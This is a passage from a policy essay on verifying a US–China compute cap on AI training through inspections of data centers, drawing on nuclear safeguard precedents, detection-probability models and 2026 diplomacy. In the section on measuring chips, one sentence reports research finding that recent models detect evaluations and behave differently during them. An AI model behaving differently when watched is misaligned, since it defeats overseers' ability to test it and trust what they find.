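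Leaving would be much harder than under a voluntary offer. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips. At military and intelligence sites, foreign inspectors could have less physical access and rely more on technical monitoring. The draft acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair. But unlike the American national security exclusion in the nuclear case, it does not exempt those sites from the checks.

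The authors accept that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they sketch a gradual path towards it. The two countries would first share limited information, then exchange confidential lists of data centers and test inspection methods on each other before any ban took effect. A voluntary offer could fit into those early stages. The argument against a voluntary offer applies once a cap is in force and governments rely on inspectors to catch violations.

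### Measuring chips instead of capability

A common objection to any nuclear model is that the IAEA measures a physical substance, while nobody can weigh an AI system's capabilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that inspectors would have to ask whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

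Testing the finished model is not a reliable substitute for inspection. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it. Testing also comes too late to prevent a dangerous model from being trained.

Under a compute cap, inspectors count chips and operations rather than measure capability. Harack and colleagues note that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. The 2025 treaty's drafters would prefer to limit capability directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

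Nuclear inspectors also rely on a substitute. They track uranium and plutonium because getting enough of the right material is the hardest step in building a bomb, though a country's ability to build one also depends on its engineers, explosives and designs. Large numbers of advanced chips play a similar part in training a leading model.

This answers the objection as far as inspection is concerned, but compute is a less stable proxy than plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb maker in ten years as it is today. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a lawful run of $10^{24}$ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP with today's methods. That is three times what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train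 its V3 model, which was close to the leading models of August 2025.

The draft tries to slow this down by banning research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors could not check compliance with that ban by counting chips. The draft would also have the technical body test the models that members train under supervision, and lower the limit if the models became too capable. The technical body would therefore have to judge capability when setting the limit, but the inspectors at each data center could keep counting chips.

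## The case against opening leading AI data centers to foreign inspectors

Some American analysts think the United States should never agree to let inspectors check a compute cap, even though inspectors may be able to do so by counting chips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take this view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the article in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can, deny China the chips it needs to keep up, and stay out of international agreements on AI.

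### Counting a general-purpose technology

Arms control usually works by counting weapons and limiting their number. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI this way, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the industry behind it. One model might produce a legal brief, a batch of phishing emails and suggestions for a new protein in a single day, and an inspector who counted the equipment would see no change. In their view, governments can't usefully inspect or cap the things that matter: chip-hours, electricity, engineers and model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model).

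According to a note in the article, Anthropic's AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this argument after a conversation with one of the authors, and they edited it. This does not affect the argument's merits.

This is a good argument against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI. It is weaker against a compute cap, which would allow both the brief and the phishing emails. It still has some force against a cap on training runs, because they are hard to tell from other work, but very little against a cap on the number of chips a state holds.

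Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on keeping track of chips. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and chips already in circulation, and they admit that the present controls have gaps. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty tender documents found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Smuggling would undermine a treaty too, but inspectors reading serial numbers inside Chinese data centers would be well placed to find smuggled chips. Dodge and Hochberg can fairly reply that export controls need only the cooperation of allies, while inspections in China need China's.

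### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing favours an agreement because it intends to break one. They argue that American law would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. They add that China is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

The evidence offered about Chinese intentions is indirect. It consists of China's record on trade agreements and comparisons with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with nuclear treaties. The German case supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. Inspection had not failed, and more of it would not have helped, because the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. The Soviet record is more mixed than the comparison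 suggests, as the INF Treaty showed.

If the United States really is the more law-abiding side, it may have more to gain from an exchange of inspectors. Anyone can learn much about American data centers from planning applications, company accounts and local newspapers, and an employee who saw a breach could go to a journalist or a court. Washington has fewer such sources in China, so its inspectors would probably discover more new information than China's would. Dodge and Hochberg say past treaties had the opposite effect, limiting what the United States could learn about Soviet weapons and letting the less scrupulous side learn more. That is hard to reconcile with the many years American inspectors spent outside the missile factory at Votkinsk.

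The argument that limits would help China catch up is stronger. If a cap allowed each country a million advanced chips when the United States had four million and China half a million, American owners would have to switch off three million, while Chinese owners could double their stock. The hardware gap is real. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But this objection applies to an equal cap on chips. A ban on large new training runs that left existing models in use would preserve an American lead if China obeyed it.

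Dodge and Hochberg also worry about the precedent set by the IAEA's origins. The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of 1953, and some of the technology and trained people that countries obtained through such arrangements ended up in weapons programmes. An AI inspectorate would likewise have to teach people from many countries how leading data centers work. Belfield would also have an international AI agency promote AI research and share access to it, a role modelled on the IAEA's. A government worried about diffusion could agree to inspections but reject that additional role.

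### Secrets in the same building

The West Germans and Japanese worried in 1967 that inspectors would carry off industrial secrets. Inspections would put more at risk in a leading data center than they did in a reactor, because the secrets are stored on the machines that inspectors want to check. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copied it would have the product of a very expensive training run without paying for it.

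Other secrets are harder to protect. An inspector can see how the operator has arranged the chips and cables just by walking through the halls. Customers' data also passes through those chips, and operators have promised to keep it private.

Military work is the most difficult problem. Under its nuclear agreement, the United States leaves whole facilities off the list of sites open to inspection for national security reasons, but an army can rent just a few racks in a commercial data center. If the government kept inspectors away from a tenth of a building with 100,000 chips, the hidden 10,000 chips could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in three days, on the round figures used earlier. The government could instead exclude the whole building, but if enough large data centers do some military work, few might be left to inspect.

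The United States already bars China from obtaining parts of this technology. Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, which is second-tier. Three days before Trump met Xi in November, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Export controls may also cover models. According to the journal version of Dodge and Hochberg's article, the department told Anthropic in a vaguely worded letter in June 2026 to treat its newest models as subject to export control, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them from public release. Opening a sample of chips to look for tampering during an inspection would give Chinese inspectors access to hardware that American companies may not sell to China.

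Espionage is also a real risk. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Around four of the intrusions succeeded. This is a good reason to distrust the Chinese government, but the group worked remotely, and an escorted inspector may be a less useful spy than an undetected hacker.

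### The drug industry's precedent

Opponents of inspection could cite biology as a closer precedent than nuclear power. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In the 1990s its members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, and the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it because companies feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield recounts.

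The companies' concern was reasonable. A tank that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so inspectors would have wanted to see working plants, and a competitor who obtained a sample of a production microbe might be able to grow more of it. Model weights pose the same problem because one small copy is as good as the original, whereas a speck of uranium dust has no commercial use.

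The Bush administration rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. The administration said the protocol would endanger confidential business information, but also that it would put national security at risk and do little to verify compliance, so it is hard to know how much the lobbying mattered. Even so, the episode suggests that an inspection scheme needs at least the tolerance of the industry in the country whose membership matters most.

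In the same decade, American chemical companies took the other side and supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors into their plants, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. So an industry with secrets to protect can be persuaded to accept inspectors if it would lose business by refusing. Persuading American AI companies would probably mean linking inspection to foreign sales, because the government already lets them buy the best chips without it.

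### Inspections that reveal only compliance

Nuclear agreements already require the IAEA to protect commercial secrets, and managed access lets the host cover equipment during a visit. These protections have been enough for the United States to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at Portsmouth. They work less well when the host thinks an inspector's own government wants the secret. The United States could refuse Chinese nationals, as it can refuse any individual IAEA inspector, but China would then have to rely on inspectors of other nationalities to report on the country it most wants to check.

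A technical answer is to let a computer see the secrets and restrict what it can tell anyone. Suppose the operator and the inspectorate set up a sealed room inside the data center. A computer there reruns a random sample of jobs to check that the operator has described them honestly, and sends out one bit for each job: pass or fail. If it checks 1,000 jobs a day, it sends out 1,000 bits a day. Stealing the trillion-weight model by this route would take

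$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{1000 \text{ bits a day}} = 8 \times 10^{9} \text{ days},$$

or about 22 million years.

A page describing a new training method comes to about 24,000 bits, far less than a model, and could leave the room in 24 days. But to send it, the computer would have to report false failures, which the operator would quickly notice because it knows which jobs were honest.

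In theory, this arrangement protects weights and customer data quite well, but each government would still have to trust the computer in the room. It also doesn't limit what inspectors see on their way in. An operator could partly address this by putting up screens, choosing the inspectors' route and keeping phones and drives out of the building.

The secrecy objection therefore depends a good deal on what the cap limits. Inspectors who only count chips don't need to connect to the network or look at models or customer files, though they will learn the building's layout. Inspectors who check a cap on training runs have to get much closer to the secrets.

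### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American companies have recently given outsiders much more access than an inspector counting chips would need. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

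OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements counter the claim that companies cannot let outsiders into buildings that hold trade secrets. Both companies evidently judged the risk worth taking, and at least at Anthropic the outsiders may see far more than a pass-or-fail result.

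Such evaluations are much weaker evidence about whether a state could admit its rival's inspectors. METR does not build models that compete with Anthropic's, whereas China has companies that would immediately use stolen weights. If an American evaluator leaked a secret, the company could sue and prosecutors could bring charges. A Chinese inspector who did the same would go home, and a treaty would probably have granted some immunity from prosecution anyway. The company also chose its evaluators and agreed on the terms with them.

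The clearest difference between METR's report and a report under a compute cap is the effect of redaction. Readers of METR's report can accept a few redactions, because the report is meant to inform the public and Anthropic has promised to keep the cuts narrow. Under a compute cap, a redaction might hide a breach, and China would have no reason to trust a report that the American government had edited. A treaty could let the host remove technical details but give it no control over the finding, which is roughly what the sealed room would achieve.

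Anthropic and OpenAI could not invite the Chinese government in the same way on their own, because export controls would apply and the decision would belong to the American government.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China talked about AI more in autumn 2026 than they ever had, but none of their main public statements included an agreement to admit inspectors.

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that two days later, before a summit with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House with Trump, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Private talks had gone further. Earlier that week, Bessent had met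 the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI, and had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

The summit turned this into a formal agreement. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account "light on details". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI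 tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

A channel like this could be valuable in a crisis, but it carries only what the sender chooses to disclose, so it can't replace inspections, which are meant to uncover what a government would prefer not to mention.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated the line about human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The most specific result was the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI. Inspectors visiting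 data centers could hardly check that, because it concerns who gives an order. When Bessent announced the understanding the next day, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which puts him close to Dodge and Hochberg on the question of pace.

Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic made the clearest public call for verification that autumn. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for governments to verify one another's commitments. Roytburg reports that loosening American chip controls was among Xi's main requests that week. If China asked for looser controls in return for admitting inspectors, it would be seeking the concession that Dodge and Hochberg most want to refuse.

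Trump's remark about a globalist scheme is an objection based on sovereignty. On this view, an elected government, not an international body, should decide what happens in American data centers. The usual reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to inspection, as the United States did with the IAEA. Governments also sometimes change their position on inspection. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection hindered arms control during the Cold War, yet by 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed to let Americans live beside one of its missile factories.

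### The appeal of a list the state can close

Someone who accepts most of these objections could still support a voluntary offer like those the nuclear-weapon states made to the IAEA, because it would address several of Dodge and Hochberg's complaints. They do not discuss such an offer and would probably oppose it, since they call international frameworks for AI a diversion at best.

The U.S. government would draw up the list of sites open to inspection, so it could leave out any data center with military customers or unreleased models. It could also refuse individual inspectors. If it discovered that China was cheating, or if an inspection came too close to a secret, it could remove a site from the list by sending a notice, without breaking the agreement. Because the United States would have promised very little, there would be much less reason to fear that American courts would hold it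 to rules that China ignored.

A short Chinese list would alarm a government that hopes to catch China breaking a cap. But a sceptic who never expected inspectors to find anything in China would lose nothing by it, and may see some diplomatic benefit in opening a few American buildings. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A visible American offer would be an easy way to reassure countries that share this worry, although it would not get them any chips.

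The remaining fear is that a small offer would lead to larger ones. Baker found that strong nuclear inspections all followed weaker ones, which encourages supporters of a treaty but ought to worry its opponents. Once inspectors had visited three data centers without incident, other governments would ask why they could not visit thirty. A wary government could avoid an open-ended commitment like the American nuclear agreement by offering its data centers for a fixed term of two or three years, after which inspections would stop unless it renewed them.

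## What inspecting a few selected data centers would detect

Supporters of voluntary inspection and supporters of binding inspection disagree about whether visits to a few data centers, chosen from a list the state wrote, can show that the state is keeping to a compute cap. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching a breach at a listed site if the list is short, but they have no chance of catching one at a site the state left off, however many inspectors there are.

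### The chance of catching a breach

Suppose a state lists $n$ data centers and inspectors visit $k$ of them each year, chosen at random. The state breaks the cap at one listed site. If inspectors always recognise a breach at a site they visit, their chance of catching this one in any year is $k/n$. If the state breaks the cap at the same site every year and inspectors make a fresh draw each time, their chance of catching it at least once in $m$ years is

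$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^m.$$

The part in brackets is the chance of missing the site in one year. Raising it to the power $m$ gives the chance of missing it every year.

The first case below uses the US nuclear figures for 2019, when inspectors visited one of the 273 listed facilities. The second uses a shorter, hypothetical list of data centers. In the third, the state breaks the cap at a site on neither list.

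| Case | Caught in one year | Caught within ten years | Rival's suspicion after ten clean years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One site in 273 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 19.4% |
| Four sites in 40 | 10% | 65% | 8.0% |
| Unlisted site | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The last column is for a rival government that starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the state is cheating. If $c$ is that starting chance and $d$ is the chance that inspectors would have caught a cheat by now, a clean record lowers the suspicion to

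$$\frac{c(1-d)}{c(1-d) + (1-c)}.$$

The rival learns almost nothing from visits to one site in 273. Visiting four sites in 40 each year would give it a fair amount of information after ten years, but a cap on AI would have to work much sooner than that, and the chance of catching the breach within three years is 27 per cent.

A small chance of being caught can still deter a state if the penalty is large enough. With a 10 per cent chance, a state should expect to lose from a breach only if the penalty is more than nine times what it gains by getting away with it. If inspectors visit only one site in 273, the penalty would have to be more than 272 times the gain. A penalty that large is hard to imagine for the United States or China, since each can veto action by the Security Council.

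### Where the simple model is too generous

The calculation assumes that the state does not know which sites inspectors will visit. In nuclear practice the state does know, and the IAEA often keeps inspecting the same facilities for years. A state that knew which four data centers inspectors had chosen could break the cap at one of the other 36, and inspectors would have no chance of catching it. Inspectors would need to choose sites at random each year, keep the choice secret until shortly before they arrived, and sometimes return to a site they had just visited.

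Inspectors may also fail to recognise a breach at a site they visit. If $q$ is the chance that they recognise it, the yearly chance of catching it falls to $qk/n$. If they inspect four of 40 sites each year and $q$ is one half, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent a year and 40 per cent over ten years.

Timing makes $q$ even smaller. Using the earlier round figures, ten thousand chips could pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in three days. If the run left no records and inspectors spent one day a year at each chosen site, they would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being there during it. Reliable logs would let them find the run later, but perhaps too late to matter. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a regime catches a forbidden run only after the owner has trained and copied the model, other states learn about it without having been warned.

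Spreading a run over several sites can help the inspectors or the cheat. Suppose a company divides a forbidden run among five of the 40 listed sites. If inspectors can recognise any one of the five parts as a breach, their yearly chance of catching it rises from 10 to 43 per cent, because they have five places to find it. But each part might look like a lawful smaller run. If a company splits the work between two sites and inspectors can recognise it only by seeing both halves, the chance is

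$$\frac{4}{40} \times \frac{3}{39} \approx 0.8 \text{ per cent}.$$

To enforce a cap on training runs, someone therefore has to add up the computing work done at all of a company's sites, including those that inspectors did not visit that year.

### What the state can take off the list

Two more quantities cover the rights that the United States kept in its nuclear agreement. Let $a$ be the chance that a state that breaks the cap does so at a listed site, and let $r$ be the chance that it removes the site from the list before inspectors get there. Their yearly chance of catching the breach is then

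$$a(1-r)\,q\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

More visits and better instruments can raise the chance to at most $a(1-r)$. It would reach that value if inspectors visited every listed site ($k/n = 1$) and never made a mistake ($q = 1$).

Excluding military sites lowers $a$, and the right to remove sites raises $r$. Suppose the rival government thinks a cheat would be as likely to use an unlisted military site as a listed site, and would have a 50 per cent chance of removing a listed site before it was inspected. Flawless inspection of the whole list would then have a 25 per cent chance of catching the breach, and a clean report would lower the rival's suspicion from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent.

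Even that is too hopeful, because the state itself chooses $a$ and $r$. A government planning a large forbidden run would use a site that inspectors could not enter, so $a$ would be close to zero in the case that worries its rival. This also hurts an honest government, which could admit inspectors to every listed building for years and still be unable to show that it had no forbidden project at an air base.

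Removing a site just after inspectors chose it would look suspicious, and the rival's intelligence agencies would surely notice. But the site might have taken on a military customer that week. If the agreement allowed removal, inspectors could report only that the site had left the list, which would not breach the agreement.

### How many large data centers there are

The value of $n$ is partly a question of fact, and the best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. In early December 2026 it covered 99 of them, most in the United States, including 15 in Texas. It counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart. A treaty would need a similar definition, because otherwise a state could list one building on a campus and leave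 out the one next door.

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. The five largest sites are all American and have 28 per cent of the total power capacity of the computing equipment at all 99 sites.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the 99 sites hold 46 per cent of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If power capacity is a fair guide to compute, the five largest sites hold roughly a fifth of American compute, and less than a third even at the top of the range. An American offer of those five sites would leave most of the country's chips unlisted, however impressive it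 sounded.

AI compute is more concentrated by owner than by location. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors could get access to many American sites by dealing with these five companies. But the companies rent much of their compute to others, and Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site or how much of it they use.

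Nobody outside China has a reliable count of its AI data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that China had three of the top 60. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, warns that the small Chinese number reflects what researchers can confirm from open sources, not where companies are building. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives much larger numbers based on official categories, with 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in China in 2023. Four visits a year would give inspectors a 7 per cent chance of choosing any particular site from a list of 60, and a 0.6 per cent chance from a list of 633.

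The known Chinese sites are fairly small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents for one of the largest, in Inner Mongolia, which is about 5 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives 32,000 for a site near Beijing. Epoch AI's estimates of chip smuggling imply that China had about two million in total through 2025, so these two sites account for about 6 per cent of it. Most of the rest is in places that outsiders have not identified, or at least have not measured.

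Smuggling makes a Chinese list harder to trust. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Owners of those chips would have a reason to stay off any list that American inspectors might use. The smuggled chips would fill 66 data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and each data center would be big enough to break a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

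### Inspecting every large site

Governments settled for inspecting a sample of nuclear plants to limit costs. That reason is much weaker for large data centers, because there are so few of them and each one is so expensive.

Suppose inspectors spent 100 person-days a year at each of the 99 sites, about as much as the IAEA spends at a British or French enrichment plant. The total would be 9,900 person-days, or one and a half times the IAEA's worldwide inspection effort in 2019. About 50 people working 200 days a year could do it. If each of them earned $3 million, the top of the range for a senior AI engineer, the annual wage bill would be $150 million. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts, cost about

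$$15.7 \times \$38 \text{ billion} \approx \$600 \text{ billion}.$$

The wages come to 0.025 per cent of that amount. Travel, equipment and disruption could make the true cost ten times higher, but the owners would still have little reason to complain. A treaty could charge them for it, so that other countries, such as Japan, would not have to help pay for inspections in Texas.

More inspections bring more false alarms. If each compliant site had a 1 per cent chance a year of appearing to violate the treaty, inspectors at 99 compliant sites would raise at least one false alarm in 63 per cent of years. The treaty would need a way to resolve false alarms before the other side used them as a reason to leave.

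Whether inspecting the large sites is enough depends mostly on how high the cap is. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss data centers that draw less than 100 megawatts. A site just below that size can hold nearly 50,000 H100-equivalents even with Huawei's less efficient chips. On the earlier round figures:

| Site | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2, about 1.5 million chips | 28 minutes | 20 days |
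| 50,000 chips | 14 hours | 19 months |
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 79 years |

To enforce a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, inspectors would have to cover thousands of chips in ordinary buildings, and visiting only the 99 giant data centers would miss most of the places where someone could break the cap. With a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, a single small site would be too slow to be much use for breaking it. But ten sites with 50,000 chips each could reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in about two months if they worked together with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to combine sites this way, and conclude that verification would have to extend to small data centers too.

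Any list also goes out of date quickly. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Of the 96 sites Epoch AI tracked in mid-November, 20 were still under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. If the state revised its list once a year, the list could leave out the most powerful data center in the country.

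### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

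Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The number of inspections alone could not settle the matter because, in the model, the chance of catching a test also depends on how many tremors look suspicious. If one of 70 suspicious tremors in a year was a test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 4 per cent chance of catching it and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the suspicious tremors to 14, the chances would rise to 21 and 50 per cent. (Both totals are invented.) Cutting the number of suspicious tremors to a fifth would therefore help more than going from three inspections to seven.

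The proposed test-ban inspections had a major advantage over a voluntary offer because a tremor could draw inspectors' attention to a place that the Soviet Union had never listed. Inspectors working from a state's own list of data centers would have no similar signal to direct them to unlisted sites, and no right to inspect those sites.

The same arguments about adequacy would come up under a compute cap. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, leaving its rival less certain. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley therefore recommends joint technical tests before either government commits to a position. Scientists did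 this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

### Turning an offer into verification

Four changes would let inspections verify a cap. Together they would take away most of what makes an offer voluntary.

Before inspections began, each state would have to declare every data center above an agreed size, including military ones, so that leaving one out would be a breach. Other governments could check the list against satellite images. Epoch AI worked out when buildings at Horinger began operating partly from moving fans and the cars parked outside. Images alone would not be enough, because a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips and has no obvious cooling fans outside. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global chip registry and records of who has held each chip. If the registry showed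 that a country had received two million chips and the data centers on its list accounted for only 1.5 million, inspectors would know to ask about the other half million. A registry would work poorly for smuggled chips, and China would have to supply honest records of the chips it makes.

Inspectors would also need to be free to choose any declared site, visit without notice, and return repeatedly to one company if its records looked odd. A rule like the one in the American nuclear agreement about treating similar companies alike would hinder this. An AI agreement could require inspections at all of the largest sites.

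The state would have to give up its right to remove sites from the inspection list unilaterally. A data center would leave the list only when inspectors had confirmed that its chips were broken or had moved to another declared site. If an owner took on a military customer, the building would stay under inspection, perhaps with managed access to the military racks. The Pentagon would find this the hardest change to accept, and presumably the Chinese army would too.

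Inspecting a few selected data centers would not find one that a state had deliberately hidden. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task from checking what known ones are doing, and it needs a right to visit suspected undeclared sites. They note that a state might refuse a visit, but that other states could presume a refusal meant a violation, and the treaty could make refusal itself a breach.

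To keep this right from being used for spying, each side could have a yearly quota of visits that the host could not veto. Suppose American intelligence had identified 20 suspicious buildings in China and one of them held a forbidden cluster. Three visits would give inspectors a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would raise that to 35 per cent. China would have to let foreigners into several innocent and possibly secret buildings, so the two governments could easily end up arguing again over whether to allow three visits or seven.

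## Which critics a voluntary offer for AI would satisfy

No government appears to have commented publicly on a voluntary offer for AI data centers. Any prediction of how governments would react has to be based on what they have said about related questions, mostly at the United Nations, and on how they received the nuclear offers.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The likely critics of a compute cap want different things, so an offer that satisfied Japan might not satisfy Pakistan.

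### States with AI industries of their own

If inspectors enforcing a cap visited data centers in France, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or China, the French, Japanese and South Korean governments could repeat the complaint of 1967, that inspection costs money and endangers secrets while competitors escape it. This is an inference, as no government seems to have made the complaint about AI yet, perhaps because no cap is close enough to worry about.

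The closest example on record is a speech by António Costa, the president of the European Council, at a UN meeting. He cited the EU's AI Act and called for "the same ambition at international level", according to a UN transcript. European companies must obey that law, so Costa may have had their foreign competitors in mind, but the speech was about keeping AI under human control.

Other governments in this position also favour common rules. Britain wants a single set of global standards (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Japan's prime minister pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that Japan launched with other governments (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Jahangir and Hendrix also describe a September appeal by Finland and Norway for independent evaluation of leading models, common standards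 and a study of a possible international institution. By Norway's count, 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch.

A government that wants common rules usually objects when its biggest competitors are exempt. A voluntary offer would probably ease that complaint, as the nuclear offers helped to do for West Germany and Japan after 1967, provided that the leading AI countries listed some new and commercially sensitive sites and inspectors used the same methods everywhere.

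The nuclear comparison is weaker for the compute cap itself, because the cap limits what AI companies compete on, whereas safeguards never limited how much electricity a German reactor could sell. If the cap left existing models in use, a Korean latecomer could not catch up. Inspections in Texas might confirm that an American competitor was obeying the cap, but they would not remove the Korean company's disadvantage. To answer that complaint, the leading countries would also have to offer something of commercial value, such as a right to license the existing models on the same terms as American companies.

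The United States seems more willing to offer its allies commercial benefits than common rules. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), the administration rejected a global framework for governing AI in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, instead urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share the benefits of AI. An ally that can easily buy chips and models may decide not to press the United States about inspectors.

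### States that want a say and a share

Developing countries have been far more outspoken, and Pakistan has come closest to stating the discrimination objection for AI. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his reasoning that if a few countries set the pace and restrictions held the others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. APP's *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter's oversight of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Pakistan's defence minister had warned the Council against "technological monopoly" a year earlier.

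Many others want to help write the rules. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa asked for an African stake in them, and Türkiye wants a UN convention. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating.

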